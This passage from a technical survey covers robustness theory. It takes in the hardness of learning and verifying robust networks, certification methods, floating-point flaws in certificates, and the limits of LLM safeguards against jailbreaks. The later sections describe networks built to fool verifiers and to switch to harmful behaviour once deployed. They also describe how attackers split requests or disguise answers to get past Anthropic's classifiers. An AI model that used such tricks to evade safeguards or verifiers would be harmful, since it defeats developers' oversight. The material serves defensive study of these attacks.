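A learner must find the key from examples. Each example rules out about half of the wrong keys, so around 140 examples are enough to determine the right one. But there are about 3 × 10³⁸ keys to check, and if the function is secure, no efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing. Learning a robust classifier is therefore infeasible here, even though data are plentiful and a small, fast one exists.

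The published constructions differ in what they assume:

| Construction | What is infeasible | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn | Learning a robust classifier by statistical queries | None |
| Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* | Learning a robust classifier by any efficient algorithm | Factoring large numbers is hard |
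| Degwekar and colleagues, with codes | The same, with an eighth of the bits flipped | One-way functions exist |
| Degwekar and colleagues, with noisy equations | The same, with about √k of k bits flipped | Solving linear equations with random errors is hard |
| Degwekar and colleagues, with hard functions | Running any robust classifier efficiently, even a known one | Some functions are hard to compute on typical inputs |

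A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The assumption that such functions exist is the weakest of the three cryptographic assumptions here, because either of the other two implies it. One-way functions can exist only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved.

New attacks on cryptography would affect some of these results more than others. An efficient factoring algorithm would break the construction that relies on factoring, and a large quantum computer could run one that is already known, but other one-way functions might remain hard to invert. Breaking keys of one fixed length would not refute any of the assumptions, because they concern how the effort grows as keys get longer. For the same reason, a faster attack that still takes more than polynomial time would not invalidate the theorems. None of the theorems uses the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

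### Do natural tasks hide a key?

Degwekar and colleagues proved, conversely, that any task with an efficient robust classifier but no efficient way to learn one yields a one-way function and, under further conditions, a weak form of public-key encryption. They would find it very surprising if a natural task such as classifying photographs yielded cryptography in this way. Their optimistic interpretation is that efficient algorithms for learning robust classifiers on natural tasks exist, but researchers have not yet found them.

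The argument has some force, but its definition of "hard to learn" is demanding because it requires one efficient adversary whose changes defeat every efficient learner. A natural task could resist all practical training methods without any such adversary, and then the converse would not apply. Human vision is also weak evidence about how much computation it takes to learn a robust classifier, since part of that learning happened through evolution.

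"Efficient" in these theorems also means only that the running time grows polynomially, so a task can be efficient in this sense and still need an impractical amount of computation. In the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, computation grows only as a power of the desired improvement, but the amount predicted for matching human performance on CIFAR-10 is infeasible.

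## The cost of proving robustness for a whole model

Even if a trained network seems robust, only a proof can establish that it is robust at every input. For the most common kind of network, a computer can in principle always decide this by checking a finite list of cases, but the length of the list makes this difficult.

### A network as a list of linear problems

Most of the networks that researchers try to verify consist of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). If we fix which units are on, every output becomes a linear function of the input, and the inputs that produce this pattern are the solutions of a set of linear inequalities. Standard software can then quickly check whether any of these inputs violates the property we want to prove.

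Athavale and colleagues use a network with two units as an example. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and

z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), output = z₁ + z₂.

Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 2.1. The first unit's sum is never negative, so we can treat that unit as always on. The second unit may be on or off, which leaves two cases:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
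- If x₁ < x₂, the output is x₁ + x₂, which is below 2.

The property therefore holds. Two undecided units would give four cases, and n undecided units give up to 2ⁿ. A network with 300 units, like those in the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, can have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

Many of these patterns can never occur, especially if the network has few inputs. Each unit in the first layer divides the input space along a flat surface. With five inputs and 50 units, these surfaces cut the space into at most about 2.4 million pieces, so the layer has at most that many possible patterns, far fewer than 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵). This is one reason proofs are easier for controllers that read a few sensors than for classifiers that read thousands of pixels.

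### What NP-completeness means here

Katz and colleagues point out that deciding whether some input makes a ReLU network violate a given property is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because anyone who has a violating input can check it quickly by running the network. It is complete because every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve all of those problems quickly, which would mean P = NP.

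The question is this hard because ReLU units can compute logic. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If true is 1 and false is 0, then

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it doesn't. A network with one such unit per clause can add up the results, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause holds. A full translation needs extra units to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that can tell whether the total ever reaches the number of clauses has solved 3-SAT.

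*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard in this sense even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. According to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), the hardness does not depend on a few finely tuned weights. But all of these results concern the hardest networks of a given size. A particular trained network can be much easier to verify, and training can be used to make it easier.

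### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness doesn't tell us how long the hardest cases take. To estimate that, theorists usually assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time for some constant c above zero. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, and its proof is formalised in the proof checker Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). Lance Fortnow discussed the news in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

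Verification is still NP-complete, because the translation from 3-SAT does not use the hypothesis. But lower bounds on running time that assumed it are no longer justified. One of them is in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), which studies the problem of deciding whether a network with d inputs and ℓ layers gives a positive output for at least one input. A known algorithm takes time of roughly N to the power (ℓ − 1)d, where N is the number of bits needed to encode the network. Assuming the hypothesis, the paper proved that no algorithm could have an exponent that grows more slowly than (ℓ + d)². That bound may still be true, but it now needs a different proof.

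OpenAI's algorithm changes nothing for anyone running a verifier. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

Even an algorithm that reached the new running time on ordinary inputs would probably not help. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. If encoding the arithmetic for each weight took only 100 logical variables, the 3-SAT problem would have n = 1.3 million variables, and exp(n/√log n) would be about e³⁴⁶⁰⁰⁰. Trying every on-off pattern of the network's 300 units takes far fewer steps, 2³⁰⁰ or about e²⁰⁸.

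### Two copies of the network

Robustness at a point involves one unknown input, the altered one, but the whole-model condition of Katz and colleagues involves two, because it requires neighbouring inputs to get nearly the same confidences. A solver must therefore represent two copies of the network, one for each input, which doubles the number of units. The two inputs also range over the entire region, and when that region is wide, the solver can determine the states of few units in advance.

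The two-unit network shows both effects. Around the point (0.8, 0.2), with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, x₁ is at least 0.7 and x₂ is at most 0.3, so both units are always on. The output is therefore 2x₁, which stays between 1.4 and 1.8, and there is only one case to solve. Bounding how much the output can change anywhere in the square when each input moves by up to 0.1 takes four cases, because the second unit can be on or off in each of the two copies of the network. The change is at most 0.2 in all four, so the network meets the whole-model condition for every tolerance above 0.2.

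Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, first ignores the ReLU constraints and solves the linear part of the problem. The bounds it derives along the way often show that a unit can only be on, or only off, so it needs no case split. Reluplex splits the remaining units into cases only when it has to.

The five-point trial tested an ACAS Xu network at three tolerances. On one machine, most proofs took between 7 and 25 minutes, but one took almost 11 hours. Five machines in parallel cut that to two and a half hours. When a violation existed, the solver sometimes found it within seconds.

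These questions were all about single points. In 2017 Reluplex could check robustness at a point for networks with several hundred units, but over a whole region only for networks with a few dozen. It therefore could not prove whole-model robustness for a 300-unit ACAS Xu network.

Katz and colleagues suggested dividing the region into parts and checking them on separate machines. But if each check compares only inputs in the same part, it misses pairs on opposite sides of a border. Athavale and colleagues avoid this by letting the parts overlap slightly.

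### Whole-model verifiers since 2024

Newer verifiers mostly prove conditions that allow for unsure answers, such as the asymmetric and symmetric ones that Athavale and colleagues compare. Both are forms of confidence-based whole-model robustness, where confidence is the probability that the network computes for its top label. For a network f, a budget ε and a threshold τ, the asymmetric condition is

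for all x and z in the region with ‖x − z‖ ≤ ε: if the confidence at x exceeds τ, then f(x) = f(z).

The symmetric condition applies only if the confidence at z also exceeds τ. If a confidence exceeds τ, the top score leads every other score by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is 1.1 when τ is 75 percent and 4.6 when it is 99 percent. This condition is linear in the scores, so a linear solver can use it.

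Better methods also use the fact that the two copies are the same network. In the two-unit example, each output lies between 0 and 2, so bounding the copies separately shows only that they differ by at most 2. Following the difference itself through the layers gives a tighter bound. The sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each change by at most 0.2, and a ReLU unit never enlarges a difference, so the output changes by at most 0.4. Athavale and colleagues' verifier, TwoSafe, follows differences in this way, but represents the possible values with sets called zonotopes, which are more precise than intervals. If the result is inconclusive, TwoSafe splits the sets and tries again.

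The verifier SABRE, from *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, splits on the differences. Let a and b be the changes in x₁ and x₂, each at most 0.1 in size. If x₁ − x₂ rises, the second unit's output rises by at most a − b, so the total change lies between a + b and 2a. If x₁ − x₂ falls, the total change lies between 2a and a + b. In both cases the total change is at most 0.2 in size. This bound is exact, and finding it took two cases instead of four.

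| Work | What the verifier proves | ReLU networks tested | Region covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Neighbouring inputs get nearly equal confidences | A few dozen units | A chosen region | Not given for whole regions |
| Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen | No label change once the top score leads by a computed margin | 20 to 2,077 units | All possible images | Up to 3 hours per pair of labels |
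| Athavale and colleagues | Confidence-based robustness | 7 to 500 units | A box, sometimes the whole input space | 1 second to 2 hours |
| *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* | An output changes by at most a set tolerance | 305 to 9,518 units | A box, very small for images | Up to 7 minutes to 2 hours |

VHAGaR, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier, gives each undecided unit a 0-or-1 variable and passes the problem to an optimiser. Whenever it stops, it returns lower and upper bounds on the smallest lead that rules out a change from one given label to another. Averaged over pairs of labels, these bounds were usually close together. For an adversarially trained MNIST network with 100 units and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, they were 57 and 58 percent of the largest lead the network can produce, and VHAGaR took about four minutes. But for a network with 550 units, the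 bounds were still 23 and 44 percent after three hours.

The size of the required lead matters more than the running time. For the 100-unit network at a budget of 0.1, the required lead was about 80 percent of the maximum, but even the most confidently classified digits in the dataset had leads of only about 73 percent. So although the proof is correct and covers every possible image, it typically guarantees nothing about a real digit.

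TwoSafe was the first tool to verify confidence-based robustness for networks of several hundred units. Its predecessor had handled 15. The largest network TwoSafe was tested on has 500 units and recognises activities such as walking from 561 sensor readings, each scaled to between −1 and 1. TwoSafe proved the asymmetric property over this whole input space in 1.4 seconds, for a confidence threshold of 60 percent and changes of up to 0.001. With changes of up to 0.01, it needed a threshold of 99 percent to prove the asymmetric property and 90 percent to prove the symmetric property. At 60 percent, it found a violation of the symmetric property.

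An ACAS Xu network took much longer although it has only 300 units, so the number of units is a poor guide to how long a proof will take. At a budget of 0.001, the asymmetric proof took 182 seconds for a threshold of 99 percent and almost two hours for 70 percent. At 60 percent it did not finish within the time limit. Those proofs cover only a box that makes up well under a thousandth of the input space and in which three of the five inputs hardly vary. The activity network has fewer layers in which errors can build up, and its developers trained it with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier.

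SABRE handles the largest networks, but its image regions are tiny. Each region contains the images within 2 to 12 brightness levels of a starting image, and SABRE compares pairs that differ by at most three levels per pixel. For the MNIST network with 9,518 units, it solved 50 of 156 problems, 23 of them without splitting. On ACAS Xu, with regions taken from the system's operating ranges and a budget of 0.1, it solved 109 of 230. Splitting on differences usually worked far better than splitting on single units, but solved fewer problems on CIFAR-10.

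### Bounds instead of cases

A verifier can avoid splitting, but it will then fail to prove some true properties. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the two standard methods. Interval bound propagation calculates a lowest and a highest value for every unit, one layer at a time. CROWN bounds each unit with linear functions of the original input, which captures how the units depend on each other.

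In the two-unit network, the first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so interval bounds put the output between 0 and 3. But the two units can't both reach their maximum, since the first needs x₂ = 1 and the second needs x₂ = 0. A linear bound takes this into account by capping the second unit's output at (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the total is at most 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, which is at most 2.5. The true maximum is 2, so the output does stay below 2.1, but neither method can prove it.

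The errors grow quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with intervals to spread the work over two processors. This moved the final bounds by up to 5.6 on an MNIST network labelled 256 × 4, and by up to 792 on a deeper one labelled 256 × 6. The bounds remained valid, but bounds that wide are almost useless for proving robustness.

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition from 2021 to 2024, starts with linear bounds and splits the problem into cases only where they fail. It can evaluate thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor, but computing CROWN bounds alone took almost 27 gigabytes of memory for a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units. Such verifiers can now prove properties of some large image networks around single images, but over a region that contains every image, almost all units are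 left undecided and the bounds become very loose.

### One constant for the whole space

A Lipschitz bound needs no cases either, and it holds at every input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certificate in its usual form. If the whole list of scores changes by at most L per unit of ℓ2 change in the input, the answer at x cannot change within a radius of

(top score − next score) / (√2 · L).

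The √2 appears because a change of length 1 in the list of scores can shift the difference between two of them by up to √2. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the radius is 0.141, or about 36/255. Computing the radius takes a single run of the network. A model that abstains when the radius is too small is robust everywhere in the sense of Leino and colleagues, and proving this requires no search through cases.

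The difficult part is training, because the network must have a small constant and still produce large leads. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained such networks with up to two billion parameters. Their weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. The product of the layers' constants is therefore 1, whereas in ordinary networks it is huge. An ordinary training step would leave the matrices no longer orthogonal, so *LipNeXt* multiplies each matrix by a small rotation instead. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, the network shifts some of its features by one position, which also preserves lengths.

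The table gives accuracies in percent. The CIFAR networks also trained on generated images, and the budgets are in ℓ2 norm.

| Data | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | not given |

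In 2021, Leino and colleagues certified 58.4 percent on CIFAR-10 at the smaller budget, so progress has been rapid. Larger networks also keep doing better, which was not true of earlier designs. But 57.0 percent clean accuracy on ImageNet is far below the 91.00 percent of the best ordinary model. A separate ImageNet network, trained for a budget of 1, had 41.0 percent clean accuracy and 22.4 percent certified accuracy.

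The budgets are also small. If every one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 size of the change is √3072, or about 55, times that amount. An ℓ2 certificate at 36/255 therefore covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to about 0.65/255, compared with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

The method is also hard to extend to transformers, the design behind most language models. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so the output can change faster as the input grows, and no single constant bounds that rate for all inputs. Some replacements for attention do have such a constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

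### Voting under noise

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, however large or irregular. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave its standard form in 2019, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the input, asks the original classifier for a label, and repeats this many times. Its answer is the most common label. If the top label has probability p₁ under the noise and no other label has a probability above p₂, the answer stays the same for every ℓ2 change smaller than

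R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With two labels, p₂ = 1 − p₁ and the radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁). For σ = 0.25 and p₁ = 0.99, it is 0.58.

The formula comes from finding the worst possible classifier with the given probabilities. With two labels, that classifier has a flat boundary. The noise leaves the input on the top label's side with probability p₁ exactly when the input is σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁) from the boundary, so the top label keeps its majority after any shorter move. If the boundary has any other shape, the same move cannot lower the top label's probability by more. This argument applies at every input, so a smoothed classifier that abstains when p₁ is too low is robust everywhere, as is a network with a known Lipschitz constant.

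In practice, nobody can compute p₁ exactly. Suppose 1,000 noisy copies of an image all get the same label. At 99.9 percent confidence, we can conclude only that p₁ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 2.5σ. With 100,000 copies in full agreement, the radius rises to 3.8σ, but this takes a hundred times as much computation. Up to one certificate in a thousand can also be wrong because of sampling error. That is tolerable for estimating accuracy on a test set, but it is a weakness if a single failure matters, because an adversary can keep trying inputs until one gets a false certificate.

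The larger the image, the more noise is needed to cover the same ℓ∞ budget, because a budget of ε on inputs with d values requires an ℓ2 radius of ε√d. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values and a budget of 4/255, that radius is 6.1. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be at least 1.6, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. The original classifier would have to recognise pictures that look like static to a person. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 requires σ of at least 0.46, nearly half the brightness range.

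### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

Almost all of these proofs concern a network that computes with exact real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, so each operation may round its result, and the order of operations can matter. For example, a standard 64-bit format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1. With rounding down, computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right therefore gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

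In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) designed networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic used to run them and switch to harmful behaviour in a chosen environment. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't solve the problem, because the deployed network still rounds.

Lipschitz certificates are not always cautious enough to absorb small rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a machine-checked certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. On three ordinary image networks, he found pairs of inputs that got different labels although the certifier had declared one of them robust at a radius covering the other. The radii were tiny, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the perturbation budgets people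 use in practice, an attack found no counterexample to any test image's certificate.

An adversary who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a constant of a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and changed the output layer to subtract its effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but in floating point the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The altered network still labelled 98.33 percent of test digits correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 digits at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the budget that the network labelled differently. Using the same method on CIFAR-10, Murray refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9 percent of them.

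Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a larger Lipschitz constant would not fix this problem. Murray's certifier keeps the constant for the exact network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs at any input within the budget. The lead has to exceed both effects combined. This certifier rejected every certificate that he had refuted, and takes only milliseconds per input. It lost few valid certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the rounding errors before deployment recovered most of those lost.

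## Robustness of language models to every prompt

Certificates for image classifiers and controllers cover a ball or box of inputs, but text has no natural equivalent of a small ball. Deleting "not" from "Do not open the attachment" reverses its meaning, while "How old are you?" and "What is your age?" mean the same thing but share no words. A limit on the number of changed words therefore includes prompts with a different meaning and excludes some paraphrases.

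Someone who wants a model to write something forbidden has no reason to stay close to an ordinary prompt. For language models, robustness of the whole model therefore usually means that no prompt leads to a forbidden output. The perturbation set U(x) then contains every possible prompt, whatever x is. If a single prompt makes the model fail, however rare that prompt is, it belongs to every perturbation set, and the robust risk is 100 percent.

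This requirement limits what the model may write but allows its answers to vary from prompt to prompt, so the proof by small steps does not apply. A program that refuses every request meets the requirement. So does a help-desk program that picks one of 500 fixed answers, provided that none of them could do harm, whatever the question. The requirement is difficult to meet with a model that writes freely and stays useful.

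Nobody can check the requirement by trying every prompt. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, prompts of 1,000 tokens. A computer testing a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ of them.

The rule for what counts as "forbidden" has to apply to prompts and outputs together, because a model can answer in code words that look innocent to anyone who hasn't read the prompt. Language models also usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution that gives every token some chance, so in exact arithmetic any text can follow any prompt. If each of 500 tokens in a forbidden text had a probability of one in 100,000, the whole text would appear with probability 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰. A requirement that forbidden text never appear therefore needs a system that excludes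 unlikely tokens or filters the output. A more sensible requirement sets a probability below which a failure doesn't count.

### A theorem about the length of programs

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that no set of safeguards can stop every harmful prompt. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement, and Vassilev adapts Gregory Chaitin's later version of this incompleteness theorem.

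If a policy blocks some prompts and prompts can have any length, the set of blocked prompts is infinite, because one can always lengthen an unacceptable prompt by adding harmless text. A checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the proof establishes the statement. Vassilev's main theorem is that for every checker there is some true statement that it never accepts, whatever proof it receives. Vassilev concludes that every policy will let some adversarial prompts through.

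For that conclusion, the unprovable truth would have to be something like "prompt x is unacceptable", which Vassilev does give as an example of a statement a checker might handle. But the proof uses a different one:

every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, the statement is true of infinitely many prompts in it.
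2. Consider a program that searches through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
3. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, and the rest of this program has a fixed length. If n is large enough, the program is shorter than n bits.
4. If the program ever output a prompt x, it would itself be a short program that outputs x, so the statement the checker had accepted would be false. The checker therefore never accepts a proof of the statement for any prompt in Γ.

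If the fixed part of the search program takes a million bits and n is two million, writing n takes another 21 bits, so the whole program has 1,000,021 bits. No checker of that size can then prove that a particular blocked prompt requires a program of more than two million bits to print it.

The result about how far text can be compressed is correct, but the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt has no bearing on whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter should block it. A long string of random characters is usually incompressible and harmless, and a dangerous request can be one short sentence.

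Every prompt in the argument also belongs to Γ, so the policy blocks it by definition. The search program can go through Γ only if some procedure separates unacceptable prompts from all others, and a filter using that procedure would make no mistakes.

A filter that refuses every prompt shows the gap. Γ then contains every prompt and all four steps still hold, so there are blocked prompts whose incompressibility the checker cannot prove, yet no prompt gets past the filter. The proof never uses the other requirement in Vassilev's definition of alignment, that the system process acceptable prompts, so the example still shows the gap even if that requirement excludes this filter.

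A second theorem is meant to cover real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length. Its proof treats separately the case in which short programs can output every blocked prompt. In that case, the statement about program length is false for all these prompts. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to accept the statement as confirming the theorem, but a checker should reject a false statement. With finitely many prompts, a perfect filter also exists in principle if each prompt has a right verdict, because a table could list every prompt with its verdict. The table would be too large to build, but that limit is unrelated to Gödel's results.

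NIST announced the result on 9 June 2026, after *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it. NIST called it a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust. It concluded that for every AI system, some prompt defeats its safeguards, which is much more than the proof establishes.

NIST gives better-founded advice. It recommends that developers search constantly for new attacks, update their safeguards against the ones they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. The long record of broken defences is good evidence for this approach, and the case for it doesn't depend on a theorem.

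Computability theory limits what a checker can certify. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that no sound checker can certify every program that never takes a forbidden action. A sound checker can still certify many of them, and simple checks certified 98.2 percent of 483,641 short programs without a mistake. This result matters for models that write and run code with no time limit. If a chatbot has a maximum reply length, anyone can find out what it does on one given prompt by running it.

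### Rewriting prompts without touching the safe ones

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study a narrower kind of defence, a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. Their theorem does concern harm. They write f(x) for a score of how far the model's response to prompt x departs from what its developers want, and D(x) for the rewritten prompt. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ and unsafe if its score is above τ. They ask for three properties:

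- Continuity: similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- Utility preservation: D(x) = x for every safe prompt.
- Completeness: f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt.

They prove that no wrapper has all three properties if the score is also continuous, the space of prompts is connected (it does not fall into separate pieces), and both safe and unsafe prompts exist.

In a simple example, prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, the score of x is x itself, and τ is 0.5. The wrapper must leave 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. But the score of 0.5 is equal to τ, not below it, so the wrapper is not complete.

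The general proof has the same structure:

1. The points that D leaves in place form a closed set. If unmoved points approach a limit, continuity keeps the limit in place too.
2. The safe region is open, which means that every safe point has only safe points close around it. This follows from the continuity of f.
3. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. The safe region is neither of these, so it is not closed, and some point z outside it is a limit of safe points.
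4. The score at z cannot exceed τ, because z is a limit of points that score below τ. It cannot be below τ, because z is not safe. So it equals τ.
5. D leaves all the safe points in place, and therefore leaves z in place as well. The score after rewriting is still τ.

Bhatt and colleagues checked the theory in the proof assistant Lean, so the only open question is whether its premises hold for real prompts and defences.

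### Where the premises fail

Continuity is the first assumption to fail in practice. On the interval, a wrapper can leave every number below 0.5 alone and replace every other number with 0. This wrapper preserves all safe prompts and makes every output safe, but it jumps at 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues give this example to show that their theorem needs continuity. Most deployed filters are also discontinuous, since they either let a request through or block it. There is no obvious reason for a filter to treat two nearly identical requests nearly identically when only one of them asks for something harmful.

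A space consisting only of texts is not connected either. No text lies between two sentences that differ by one word, so each text is an isolated point. Bhatt and colleagues respond that one can always extend the scores of finitely many observed prompts to a continuous function on a connected space, and that the theorem holds for every such extension. This is true, but the point z where the wrapper fails may then be one of the added points, which no user can type.

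Suppose there are only four prompts, at 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 on the interval. The rule D(x) = min(x, 0.4) is continuous. It leaves both safe prompts unchanged and moves both unsafe ones to 0.4, so every output is safe. It breaks the utility condition only between 0.4 and 0.5, where there are no prompts.

For finite sets of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues also prove, without assuming continuity, that a wrapper that preserves safe prompts and makes every prompt safe must send at least two different prompts to the same rewrite. But any refusal does this too, and they acknowledge that such a defence works by losing information in this way. One useful consequence they draw is that a system for detecting attackers must read the prompts before the wrapper changes them.

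The theorem also depends on its treatment of borderline prompts. By Bhatt and colleagues' definitions, a prompt that scores exactly τ is neither safe nor unsafe, yet completeness forbids that score after rewriting. If a score of exactly τ were acceptable, D(x) = min(x, 0.5) would have all three properties on the interval. They accept that the theorem is harmless if a response at the threshold is benign, such as a polite refusal.

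In more than one dimension, moving the threshold doesn't always help. If prompts are points in a plane and the unsafe ones fill the interior of a disc, no continuous rewriting can move every unsafe prompt out of the interior while leaving all other prompts unchanged, because that would tear the disc. So continuity can be an obstacle even when borderline prompts are harmless, though a discontinuous filter avoids it.

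A defender can also accept changing or blocking some safe prompts. If every number on the interval is a prompt, the rule min(x, 0.4) is complete but needlessly changes the safe prompts between 0.4 and 0.5. An abstention band around a decision boundary involves the same trade-off. Anthropic describes its classifiers for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, in similar terms. They block a "safety margin" of requests that are not clearly safe, including some benign ones, and the company made this margin larger than for earlier models.

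### Does the failure spread beyond the boundary?

One borderline prompt would hardly matter, so Bhatt and colleagues also ask when a continuous wrapper must leave clearly unsafe prompts unsafe. Let K be the wrapper's Lipschitz constant, and let ℓ be the largest change in score between a prompt and its rewrite, per unit of distance between them. If the score rises from the borderline prompt z at a rate above ℓ(K + 1) in some direction, the wrapper cannot lower it enough, and a region of prompts stays unsafe.

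The condition fails whenever the wrapper moves prompts in the direction where the score falls fastest, because ℓ is then as large as the score's steepest slope. The result therefore applies only to wrappers that move prompts mostly perpendicular to that direction.

Their experiments fit this reading. They scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to prompts arranged on a grid by how indirectly they ask for unsafe content and how much they appeal to authority. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. The first wrapper they tried changed nothing, so all 66 stayed unsafe, as any theory would predict. A smooth wrapper that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction of improvement left 68 cells unsafe, and the theorem had predicted only three of these.

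They also tried discontinuous wrappers, which could jump to a safer cell nearby. With jumps of up to three steps on the grid, 29 cells stayed unsafe. With up to five steps, only 3 did, and with up to eight, none did. The grid is far too small to support conclusions about all prompts, but it shows how much requiring continuity limits a wrapper.

Bhatt and colleagues list the defences that their theorems do not cover:

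- training the model itself to behave safely
- changing the model's architecture
- blocklists and classifiers with sharp cut-offs
- filters on the output
- combinations of several defences, including ones that may reject a prompt
- human review

This includes nearly everything that developers rely on. The theorems also don't cover a model with no unsafe prompts, and by their measure GPT-5 Mini had none on the grid at a threshold of 0.5. The trilemma does rule out a smooth rewriting step that users would never notice and that would fix an unsafe model completely.

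### What current defences miss, refuse and cost

Neither argument rules out a useful model that withstands every prompt, so the remaining evidence comes from attempts to build one. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four defences that Anthropic had built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

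The oldest of the four uses one classifier to read prompts and another to read answers. Attackers got past it by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or by having the model disguise its answer. The exchange classifier therefore reads each answer together with its prompt. The two-stage version saves computation by sending only about 10 percent of the traffic from a lightweight classifier to a better one. In the production version, the first stage is a probe, a linear classifier that uses numbers the language model has already computed while writing. It passes on about 5.5 percent of the traffic.

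Participants searched for a single strategy that would get answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight and those answers met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answers.

| Defence | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refused share of real traffic (percent) | Computing cost (oldest = 100) |
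|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038 | 150 |
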